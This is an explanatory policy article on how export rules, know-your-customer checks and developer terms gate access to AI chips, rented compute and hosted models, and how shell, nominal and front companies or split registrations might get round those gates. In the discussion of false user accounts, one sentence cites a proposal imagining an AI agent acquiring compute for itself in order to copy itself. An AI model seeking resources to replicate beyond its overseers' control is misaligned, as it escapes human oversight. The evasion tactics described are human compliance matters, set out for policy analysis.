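# Registration requirements for AI compute and frontier models, and the nominal entities they attract

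## What does it mean to tie AI access to registration?

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, of which Nvidia's are the best known. Few organisations own such chips in large numbers. Most rent computing power ("compute") from a cloud provider, or send requests to a finished model that an AI company hosts. Governments and suppliers increasingly reserve chips, compute and the most capable models for customers who register, show who they are and meet set conditions. A registration gate is a rule that gives access only to entities that a supplier or public authority has recorded and accepted. The registry is the body that keeps the record and decides on applicants, and it can be an agency, a cloud provider or an AI company.

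Suppose a company headquartered in China wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre. US export rules measure chip power in total processing performance (TPP). One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the order comes to almost 16 million. Under a US rule of November 2026, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre it ships to will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered there. The data centre turns the order down. A month later, a company newly registered in Singapore, whose papers list Singaporean owners, places the same order, and the 12-million limit does not apply to it. The new company may have its own plans for the compute, or it may exist only to pass it on.

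The example is invented, but it follows a pattern described in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In the mid-2020s, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position. It also makes ownership part of the check, because BIS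 expects companies to try to get round the limit "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

### Registration, identity checks, licences and tiers

Registration in the narrow sense is an entry in a record. The applicant supplies a name, an address and whatever else the form asks for, and the registry confirms that the details are in order. It does not have to judge whether the applicant should have the service.

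A know-your-customer (KYC) check goes further. The supplier establishes who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the service for. Banks developed the practice to combat money laundering. The term covers checks of very different depth. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes "authenticated account identity", where the platform knows which customer sent which request, from full regulatory KYC. A company can pass the lighter check without disclosing its owners.

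A licence is a public authority's permission for a particular transaction or activity, and the authority can refuse it even when the applicant's identity is not in doubt. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The agency changed the policy it used to judge these sales, though the buyers were the same companies as before.

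Access tiers divide a service into levels, by amount of compute or by model capability, and set separate eligibility conditions for each. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a tier based on quantity, which allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP per year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. BIS declined to enforce the rule from May 2025 and has since rescinded it. Tiers for hosted models are based on capability. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's Vertex AI places designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, under a separate tier of abuse monitoring.

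| | What the decision-maker examines | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether the required particulars are complete and in order | The registry |
| KYC check | Who the customer is, who controls it, what it wants the service for | The supplier |
| Licence | A particular transaction or activity, judged against policy | A public authority |
| Access tier | Whether the customer meets the conditions for a given amount of compute or a given model | The supplier, or the authority that sets the tiers |

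In practice the gates depend on one another. Under the November 2026 rule, the chip supplier is to collect evidence of the data centre's own KYC checks, so suppliers may need to see their "customers' customers" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). In the example, whether anyone asks BIS for a licence therefore depends on what the Malaysian data centre finds, or fails to find, about the Singapore company, and such private checks vary in quality.

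### Five kinds of applicant

Discussion of evasion tends to run together several things that call for different responses.

A shell company has no significant operations or assets. It can be lawful. Founders often register a company before it has staff or revenue, and corporate groups use shells to hold property or a single contract. A genuine AI start-up may be hard to tell from a shell on paper in its first weeks.

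A nominal entity is an organisation that exists mainly to qualify for access and has little or no activity of its own. Its owners may be open about who they are. Suppose a rule gave every registered company an allowance of 1,700 chips. A group with one company could register four more and claim five allowances. A KYC check would find nothing false, because every name on the forms would be correct. Only an aggregation rule, which counts related entities as one when applying a limit, would stop the group.

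A front company acts for a person or company, its principal, that it does not disclose. It may have an office, employees and real customers, so evidence of genuine activity does not rule out that it is a front. Its record is false only about who the principal is. If it obtains access as the approved recipient and passes it to an unapproved principal, the result is diversion.

If the Singapore company listed its restricted Chinese parent as its owner, the data centre would have the information it needed, and the outcome would depend on how the rule defines a restricted customer. A rule based only on the place of registration would let the subsidiary in. The November 2026 rule classifies a direct customer by its ultimate parent, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) explains, and so treats the subsidiary like the parent.

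A false user account may have no organisation behind it at all. Someone signs up under an invented identity, or under the name of a real person who never applied. Ordinary identity verification works best in this case. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add an unusual variant in which an AI agent tries to acquire compute for itself, for instance to copy itself. They see requiring every customer to be a legitimate legal entity as a safeguard against that too.

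The Singapore company could be a shell, a nominal entity and a front at once, and a registry that establishes the first has not established the other two. Whether a rule identifies the person behind a front depends largely on how it defines ownership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) counted as a beneficial owner any individual who holds at least 25 percent of a customer or who "exercises substantial control" over it. A share register can settle the percentage, but if a front company's principal owns no shares, only the control test would identify them. That test is much harder to apply because control can rest on a loan, a contract or a family tie.

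### Why compute and hosted models can be gated

A registration requirement works only if applicants cannot easily avoid it. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that frontier models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that the upfront expense and economies of scale push AI developers towards renting from a few large providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rule that binds those firms therefore covers much of the market for large-scale compute. This argument has weakened since then, because data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, built partly to serve Chinese demand, have given customers more providers to choose from. Chip production remains concentrated, which helps explain why the November 2026 rule starts with the companies that ship the hardware.

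Rented compute is also metered. Providers bill by chips and hours, so they already hold the data for a usage limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation:

Compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100's TPP corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the Chinese company in the example had rented its 1,000 chips for 30 days and kept them 40 percent busy, the total would have been about 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider could calculate this without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell large training runs from everyday use of a finished model. To learn what data a model was trained on, however, they think providers would need access to the customer's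 code and data.

The total is reliable for each customer, but its usefulness depends on who counts as a customer. A developer that spreads its work over several providers, or over several companies, appears as several modest users. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore calls for a platform on which cloud providers share information, and Egan and Heim also wanted providers to cooperate against evasion. Sharing would connect the accounts held under one company's name, but it would not by itself reveal that two companies with different names belong to the same developer.

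A provider can also cut off access to rented compute at any moment. Egan and Heim note that nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud customer has computing power only while the provider supplies it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sums up the appeal of rented compute in the words "traceable, auditable, and revocable". Revocation stops only future use, so a customer who finishes training a model before the provider closes the account can keep the model.

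Hosted models share these properties, often in a stronger form. The developer and perhaps a few cloud partners hold the model, and every request passes through their servers under some customer's account. *Beyond Training* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock service, which identifies each customer and keeps audit logs. Visibility still varies with the contract. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers can have their content left out of the logs with OpenAI's approval, or opt for no retention at all.

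None of this applies to a model that people can download. A model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, are in practice a set of files. A developer can ask for a name and an affiliation before the download and attach terms of use, but the recipient can then run the model on any hardware powerful enough. The developer receives no requests, so it cannot meter use or stop it by closing an account. Egan and Heim's point about exported chips applies more strongly to weights because, unlike a chip, the files can be copied without limit. A registration form for weights therefore checks only the first recipient. A registry can still control the compute needed to run or retrain the model at scale, but smaller models need little of it.

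### Where the idea came from

Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI compute in 2023, when the idea was already under discussion and Microsoft had suggested something similar. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim wanted identity checks mainly so that the government could see who was building frontier models and get warning of sudden advances. They also wanted to close a gap in the export controls, which did not stop actors in China from renting controlled chips remotely. A bill of July 2023 would have barred such use, but Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought it would cost US providers business and drive Chinese developers to build capacity that the US could not monitor. Their scheme would apply only to customers above a threshold of total computation.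 Providers would keep records on these customers, report those that matched high-risk profiles, and refuse particular entities if the government ordered it.

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 was aimed instead at foreign actors who use American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and was meant to give investigators records they could request. It set no minimum size for identity checks, so even free trials counted. Providers would collect the names of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, along with addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and would keep the records for two years after the account closed. They would also need procedures for refusing, restricting or closing an account when they could not form "a reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. The proposal covered AI through a further duty to report the training of large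 models that could assist cyberattacks. The identification rules did not apply where the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A newly formed American company would itself have counted as a US person, so only the check on its owners would have kept foreign customers from avoiding the rules by incorporating in the United States.

Heim and colleagues, also in 2024, built on the Commerce plan but asked for much more. Compute providers would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules by cutting off access. The checks would extend to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, and an AI company could not avoid them by classing its use of its own data centres as internal. Identifying customers would let a regulator connect a large training run to a developer it can hold to account.

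Critics see such schemes as surveillance. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, responds that KYC covers information about customers, not their private content, as it does in banking. That response is fair for identity checks, but it fits less well with the wider role Heim and colleagues have in mind, in which providers would also classify workloads, though largely from technical and billing data they already hold.

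The Commerce proposal stalled. When the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of that year, but none came. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders the proposal was meant to implement. A copy that the policy database AGORA collected that March was still labelled a proposal, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew it. The US government eventually regulated rented compute through the export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule concerns chips sent abroad. The National Law Review interprets it as not covering compute rented from data centres inside the United States, where the 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify their foreign customers.

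## What must a customer show to get restricted chips, computing power or models?

The November 2026 rule is one of several registration requirements in force at the end of that year, and most of them leave the first check to a private company. A customer that wants to buy restricted chips gives its documents to the seller, which applies to BIS for a licence or concludes that it needs none. A customer renting chips deals with a data centre, and one seeking a hosted model deals with the model's developer. The requirements also count different things, such as the units of a product, the chips at a data centre or the organisations attached to one identity document. Whether registering an extra company helps a customer depends largely on what is counted.

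### Buying chips in China

A January 2026 rule opened case-by-case licence review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must make nine certifications, and without them the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will refuse the licence (Federal Register, 2026).

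Several of the certifications concern the US market rather than the buyer. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received to date. If US customers had received 400,000 units, at most 200,000 could go to China and Macau. A Chinese group could not raise this limit by registering more buyers, because it applies to the chip model rather than to each buyer.

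Most of the certifications about the buyer concern how the chips will be used. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes. It also confirms that nobody on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, takes part in the sale or gets remote access. It describes the physical security at the buyer's site and passes on the buyer's own account of its KYC procedures.

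If the buyer intends to rent the chips out, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. This includes companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of the eight. Such a buyer must also agree not to give the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises it.

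The rule requires much stronger evidence about the chips than about the buyer. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. No outside body has to examine the buyer in this way, and the exporter relies on what the buyer reports about its screening and customers. BIS says that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, but it can decide how to do so. A front company with an orderly KYC manual could probably meet the documentary requirements, and the outcome would then depend on whether BIS looked further.

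The relaxation applies only to chips that go directly from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports from a third country and to exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. A Shenzhen company could therefore get a case-by-case review for H200s at home, while its Singapore subsidiary would face that presumption for the same chips. For chips of this class, a foreign subsidiary is a disadvantage if the parent can meet the conditions itself. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is too powerful to qualify in either place.

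### The ultimate-parent test

The treatment of the Singapore subsidiary stems from a November 2023 licence requirement, which BIS restated on 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether the requirement still applied to subsidiaries outside China, and the guidance confirmed that it did. A seller needs a licence to export advanced chips to any company that is based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. Below, "restricted company" means a company that meets either part of this test.

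Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that BIS issued the guidance on a Sunday, which is rare. A company that registered a foreign subsidiary after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule might have believed the subsidiary could buy chips freely, but BIS maintains that it never could.

The test has no minimum quantity, so a customer cannot avoid it by dividing an order between several subsidiaries. Adding an intermediate holding company does not help either. If a Shenzhen company owns a Cayman Islands company that owns a Singapore company, the Singapore company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The seller has to establish where the ultimate parent is before shipping, usually from documents the customer supplies.

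In September 2025, BIS extended the controls on certain listed companies to affiliates in which they hold 50 percent or more. The rule could cover a Singapore company with a Singaporean ultimate parent if a listed Chinese company owned half of it. BIS soon suspended the rule. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) ends the suspension on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". When the rule is in force, a seller has to know the size of each shareholding as well as the ultimate parent.

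### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for anyone sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. BIS chose these countries because it saw "an unacceptable risk of diversion", as quoted in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

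BIS reviews the applications case by case. It considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the destination's own export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS can therefore reject a Malaysian company with spotless records if it finds Malaysia's enforcement weak.

Recipients based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement and do not have to apply to BIS for that status. The supplier reports each month on the transactions for which it relied on the exemption. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following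 month, so BIS may learn of a questionable recipient only after the chips have arrived.

The exemption makes an American parent company valuable. Two Malaysian data centres could have the same owners, staff and customers in practice, yet only the one with a parent in the United States would receive chips without a licence. A US shell company might be enough if BIS accepted a registered address as a headquarters, but not if it looked for the place where managers run the business. The supplier makes the initial judgement about whether a customer qualifies.

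The summaries disagree about whether the licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Jones Day, Katten and WilmerHale mention only the other five countries. If Holland & Knight is right, the Emirates provision is the rule's clearest example of a registration requirement, since an exporter could avoid the licence only by dealing with entities that the US government had already accepted.

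Companies that design chips but have others make them face a similar test. Foundries and chip-packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. According to Holland & Knight, only designers based in Taiwan or one of two groups of favoured countries can be authorised. Israeli designers therefore face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. Foundries must check both the designer's location and its ultimate parent's, so moving only one of them to a favoured country would not be enough.

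### Renting computing power

The 12-million limit on the computing power that data centres abroad provide to restricted companies is in the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations. It applies to aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips in a group. The National Law Review converted the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
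| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 758 H100s would fill 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. With current hardware, a data centre reaches the limit at five racks, so it need not be large to come under the rule. The limit is less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance per customer, but that allowance applied to shipments, while the new limit applies to the capacity a data centre makes available.

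Data centres cannot avoid the limit by dividing their capacity among buildings that work together. BIS adds up the chips at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link two sites. Unlinked sites count separately, even if the same customer rents from both. None of the law firms describes a worldwide total for each customer.

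BIS also relies on an older provision, section 744.23, which requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" that is a restricted company. According to BIS, this has always covered data centres where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre, it uses about 4.7 million TPP, well below the 12 million limit, but 60 percent of the capacity, so the chips would need a licence under section 744.23. If it rents 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it uses only 20 percent of the capacity but almost 16 million TPP, so the chips would need a licence under the newer provision.

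Many suppliers had read section 744.23 more narrowly, in line with BIS's own earlier advice on rented capacity. BIS now tells companies in violation to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. WilmerHale doubts that the agency has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore narrow the rule, which is binding in the meantime.

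### Whose use counts towards the 12 million?

Law firms word the limit differently. Katten describes a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", and *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* also uses the singular. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale use the plural, "companies". The difference matters if several restricted companies use the same data centre.

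Suppose three Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. Each can use about 6.3 million TPP, and together they can use about 19 million. The data centre's supplier needs no licence under section 744.24 if the limit applies to each customer separately, but it does need one if all restricted customers count together. If customers are counted by corporate group, the answer depends on whether the three companies have the same parent.

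The wording that the law firms quote favours counting customers together. The National Law Review quotes the test as whether a data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'". The limit therefore applies to the data centre, and "aggregate" refers to a sum over chips. WilmerHale likewise explains that BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at one data centre or across linked ones. A singular noun in a legal text usually covers the plural too, so Katten may not have meant that each customer has its own limit. None of the firms describes a count by corporate group.

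A limit per customer would also defeat BIS's aim of stopping evasion through spin-offs, because a Chinese group could gain another 12 million TPP with every subsidiary it registered. These are good reasons to expect a combined count, but the law firms disagree on whether BIS requires one. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the point afterwards. Until then, a cautious supplier would add together the TPP it supplies to all restricted customers.

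Under a combined count, creating a nominal subsidiary that openly names its Chinese parent does not help the group, because the subsidiary's chips go into the same total. The group has a strong reason to use a front company that passes as unrestricted, since that company's use is not counted at all. The ownership check is therefore the most important part of the rule.

### What the data centre has to find out

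A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability of that use. The supplier must be able to document the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Under Note 3 to the new section, those checks must cover whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of persons located or based in a restricted country.

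This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based. Holland & Knight reads the note as extending "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day goes further and describes the restricted group as including entities that individuals in those countries own or control. Suppose a businessman in Shanghai personally owns the Singapore company that wants 1,000 H100s. No other company owns it, so on a narrow reading its ultimate parent is in Singapore. The KYC check should still identify him as the owner. It is less clear what the supplier must do then, but it could hardly treat the order as routine.

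If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless it resolves the matter before shipping, so a supplier that prefers not to ask is worse off than one that asks and gets a satisfactory answer. Most KYC schemes, by contrast, let the supplier decide how much doubt to tolerate when a file is incomplete. The BIS presumption applies only when the data centre fails to answer, so a well-prepared customer with a complete set of false papers would not raise this red flag.

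Data centre operators may also have no right under existing contracts to the information they now need, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that a name, a shipping address and a signed statement of intended use may no longer be enough. Customers share machines, workloads move between sites, and an intermediary can hide who benefits.

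BIS has tried to deal with intermediaries. According to the preamble that Holland & Knight quotes, the limit also covers an unrestricted customer that trains advanced models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides such models to one. If the Singapore company is independent but trains a model on contract for a developer in Beijing, its 1,000 chips count towards the limit. To apply the limit, a data centre has to know what its customer does as well as who owns it.

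The duties continue after the chips are installed. A data centre that lawfully received its chips needs authorisation if it later begins to provide restricted access above the limit, even if it had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients so in advance. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS grants this period to centres providing "significant" computing power but does not define the word.

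Under one exclusion in the section, a data centre may provide any amount of computing power to restricted companies for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exclusion depends on evidence of how they are used, which an identity check does not provide. The section does not exempt data centres run by American companies. A US cloud provider that needs no licence under the five-country requirement to receive chips in Malaysia may still need one because of whom it serves.

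### Hosted models

The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights. Apart from a brief US restriction on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, access to hosted models has depended mainly on conditions set by their developers. The developers change these conditions often and can do so without any public procedure.

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for developers who wanted to use its more advanced models through its programming interface. Someone from the organisation had to present a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for one person to set up accounts for dozens of empty companies, but it is a small obstacle for a group that can call on dozens of employees. The document also identifies only the person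 vouching for the organisation, not its owners.

OpenAI treats cybersecurity separately because the same skills serve defenders and attackers. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it let individuals verify their identity, companies request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models apply to an invitation-only programme. It has since said it will use another programme, Daybreak, to extend access with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic set up three cyber tiers in October 2026, one of which is reportedly open only to organisations. Such a condition gives an independent security researcher a reason to register a company. The company would be a nominal entity even if the researcher were honest, and Anthropic would learn little from it that it could not learn from the researcher directly.

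Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies, wherever they operated, that were more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it does not support, such as China. OpenAI's published policy at the time was a list of supported countries and territories, and it warned that it might block accounts used from elsewhere. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would have failed Anthropic's ownership test but could have met OpenAI's location condition, though OpenAI was free to refuse it on other grounds.

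Anthropic's test also differs from the one BIS uses. If two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 percent of a Singapore start-up, their combined 60 percent appears to exclude the start-up from Anthropic's services, but neither company is clearly its ultimate parent under BIS's test. The same customer can therefore be restricted for one supplier and acceptable to another, so a supplier cannot safely rely on a check that another company made for a different rule.

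### Public computing programmes

Governments also reserve computing power for applicants they want to support. The incentive to register is a subsidy, and eligibility depends more on an applicant's size, age and purpose than on its owners' nationality.

The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, accepts researchers and educators at US institutions. Applicants submit a project for review. Start-ups and small businesses have been eligible if they hold a federal grant, which means that another agency has already examined the company. A newly registered shell company would therefore not qualify on its registration documents alone.

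The EU's AI Factories, built around public supercomputers, offer start-ups and other small companies free computing time for innovation projects. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise allows at most 249 employees and limits turnover or assets. A company must also count the staff and finances of enterprises that control it or that it controls, and a proportionate share for holdings of 25 to 50 percent. A large group therefore cannot become eligible by registering a subsidiary with ten employees, if it declares the connection.

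IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, subsidises access to chips for start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. For start-ups, it has relied on recognition by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. The department recognises only young companies below a turnover ceiling, and excludes any business formed by splitting up or reconstructing an existing one. This exclusion targets one kind of nominal entity, but it is harder to apply to a company that an established business sets up with new staff on paper and no transferred assets.

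### The gates compared

| Gate | What it counts | Limit | Who qualifies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China (January 2026) | TPP of each chip model | Half of US shipments of that model | Buyers in China or Macau with no barred use or user | Exporter, US laboratory (chips only), BIS |
| Chips to restricted companies outside China (guidance of May 2026) | Each transaction | None; any quantity needs a licence | BIS presumes refusal | Exporter, then BIS |
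| Chips to five countries (November 2026) | Each transaction | None; any quantity needs a licence | Licence holders; recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt | BIS for licences; supplier for the exemption, with monthly reports |
| Rented compute, section 744.24 (November 2026) | Chips available to restricted companies at one data centre or linked centres, probably all customers together | 12 million TPP without a licence | Restricted companies below the limit; above it, case-by-case review | Data centre, supplier, then BIS |
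| Rented compute, section 744.23 (as BIS reads it) | A restricted company's share of a data centre | 50 percent of total compute without a licence | Restricted companies that are not the main user | Data centre, supplier, then BIS |
| OpenAI organisation verification (2025 terms) | Organisations per identity document | One every 90 days | Organisations with a representative from a supported country | OpenAI |
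| Anthropic ownership rule (September 2025) | Ownership by companies in unsupported regions | 50 percent | Companies at or below the limit | Anthropic |
| NAIRR pilot | Projects | Allocation after review | Researchers and educators at US institutions; small companies with a federal grant | Programme reviewers |
| EU AI Factories | Enterprises, with related ones added | 249 employees, plus financial limits | Start-ups and other small companies | The programme |
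| IndiaAI | Recognised start-ups and other eligible users | Age and turnover ceilings for start-ups | Start-ups not split off from an existing business; researchers, students, public bodies | The trade department, for start-up status |

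## When does it pay to register a nominal entity?

In most countries, registering a company costs little compared with buying even a few advanced chips. A nominal entity is therefore worth registering whenever it gives the applicant enough additional access, compared with applying openly, to outweigh the cost and the risk of exposure. How much access it adds depends on what the registration requirement counts and why the applicant wants to use another name.

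### Four motives

Some applicants want to multiply an allowance, as a group does when it registers four more companies to claim five allowances instead of one.

Others register nominal entities to stay under a threshold. If orders above a certain size need a licence, a buyer can split its order into parts too small to need one. It gets no more than a licence would have allowed, but avoids the application, the delay and the chance of refusal.

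A company that the rules exclude has to hide its ownership, and one front company is enough if it looks independent. Rearranging the group on paper often achieves nothing. For instance, moving the parent company from Shenzhen to Hong Kong does not help, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

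Finally, an applicant may want to claim a favoured category. Various gates favour start-ups, researchers, cybersecurity defenders, organisations over individuals, or domestic companies over foreign ones. A single entity is again enough, and everything on its form may be true. A programme for new businesses can easily check a company's age, but the company's owners may have been in business for decades.

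A measure against one motive for registering a nominal entity may have no effect on another. An aggregation rule, which counts affiliated companies as one, stops a group from collecting five allowances through five companies, but it doesn't catch a front company whose affiliations are hidden. An ownership check may identify the principal behind a front, but it doesn't address an honest researcher who registers a company to count as an organisation, because that researcher isn't hiding ownership.

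### Telling names from applicants

Computer scientists encountered this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' machines store files or do calculations for one another. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) gave that name to one participant presenting several identities. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet.

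Without such an authority, a participant can directly confirm that two others are distinct only by setting them a task that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur found two weaknesses in such tests. First, a participant with 50 times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as 50 participants. Similarly, a large company can pass many times over any test that a three-person start-up can pass. Second, if the tests take place one after another, a single participant can pass any number of them by reusing the same resources. An applicant could show an office and two employees to one cloud provider in March, then show the same office and employees to another provider in April under a different company name.

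AI registries have an advantage over peer-to-peer networks because they can rely on passport offices and company registers. But according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, central certification works only if the authority gives each applicant exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person process. A passport office comes close to this for people, but a company register does not attempt it, since one person may lawfully own 50 companies. A certificate of incorporation proves that a company exists, but does not show whether its owner has already collected an allowance under another name.

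Douceur also warned against relying on identifiers that someone else issues for another purpose. One storage network he discusses identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed change in how machines obtained addresses would have undermined this method. An AI registry that relies on company numbers has a similar weakness. If a country makes incorporation faster and cheaper, nominal entities also become faster and cheaper to create, even if the registry's rules stay the same.

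### Dividing a limited supply

Suppose ten applicants each need 200 units of computing power and the registry has 1,000 units to allocate. All numbers in this example and in the detection calculations below are illustrative. Equal division gives each applicant 100 units. If one applicant registers as five companies, the registry divides the units among fourteen names. Each name gets 71.4 units, so that applicant collects 357, and the other nine each lose more than a quarter of their share.

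Five companies give the splitter more than it needs, so registering five makes sense only if it can resell the surplus or use more than it admitted. If it wants only its 200 units, three companies are enough, since they bring in 250.

A developer can still gain by splitting into several companies even if the registry checks need. Suppose the registry establishes that the five companies together need only 200 units, or 40 each, and caps each company at its need. Because 40 is less than an equal share, each of the five receives its full 40, for a total of 200, while each of the other developers gets 88.9. To remove the gain, the registry must also divide the units in proportion to need. Total need is 2,000 units, twice the supply, so everyone gets half of what they need. The splitter's companies then get 20 units each, or 100 together.

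| How the registry divides 1,000 units | Splitter applies once | Splitter applies as five |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 357 |
| Equal shares, capped at verified need | 100 | 200 |
| In proportion to stated need, unverified | 100 | 357 |
| In proportion to verified need | 100 | 100 |

If nobody verifies need, proportional division offers no protection. The five companies each claim 200 units and together collect 357 again. The splitter wouldn't even need to register them, because a single applicant that claims 1,000 units also gets 357.

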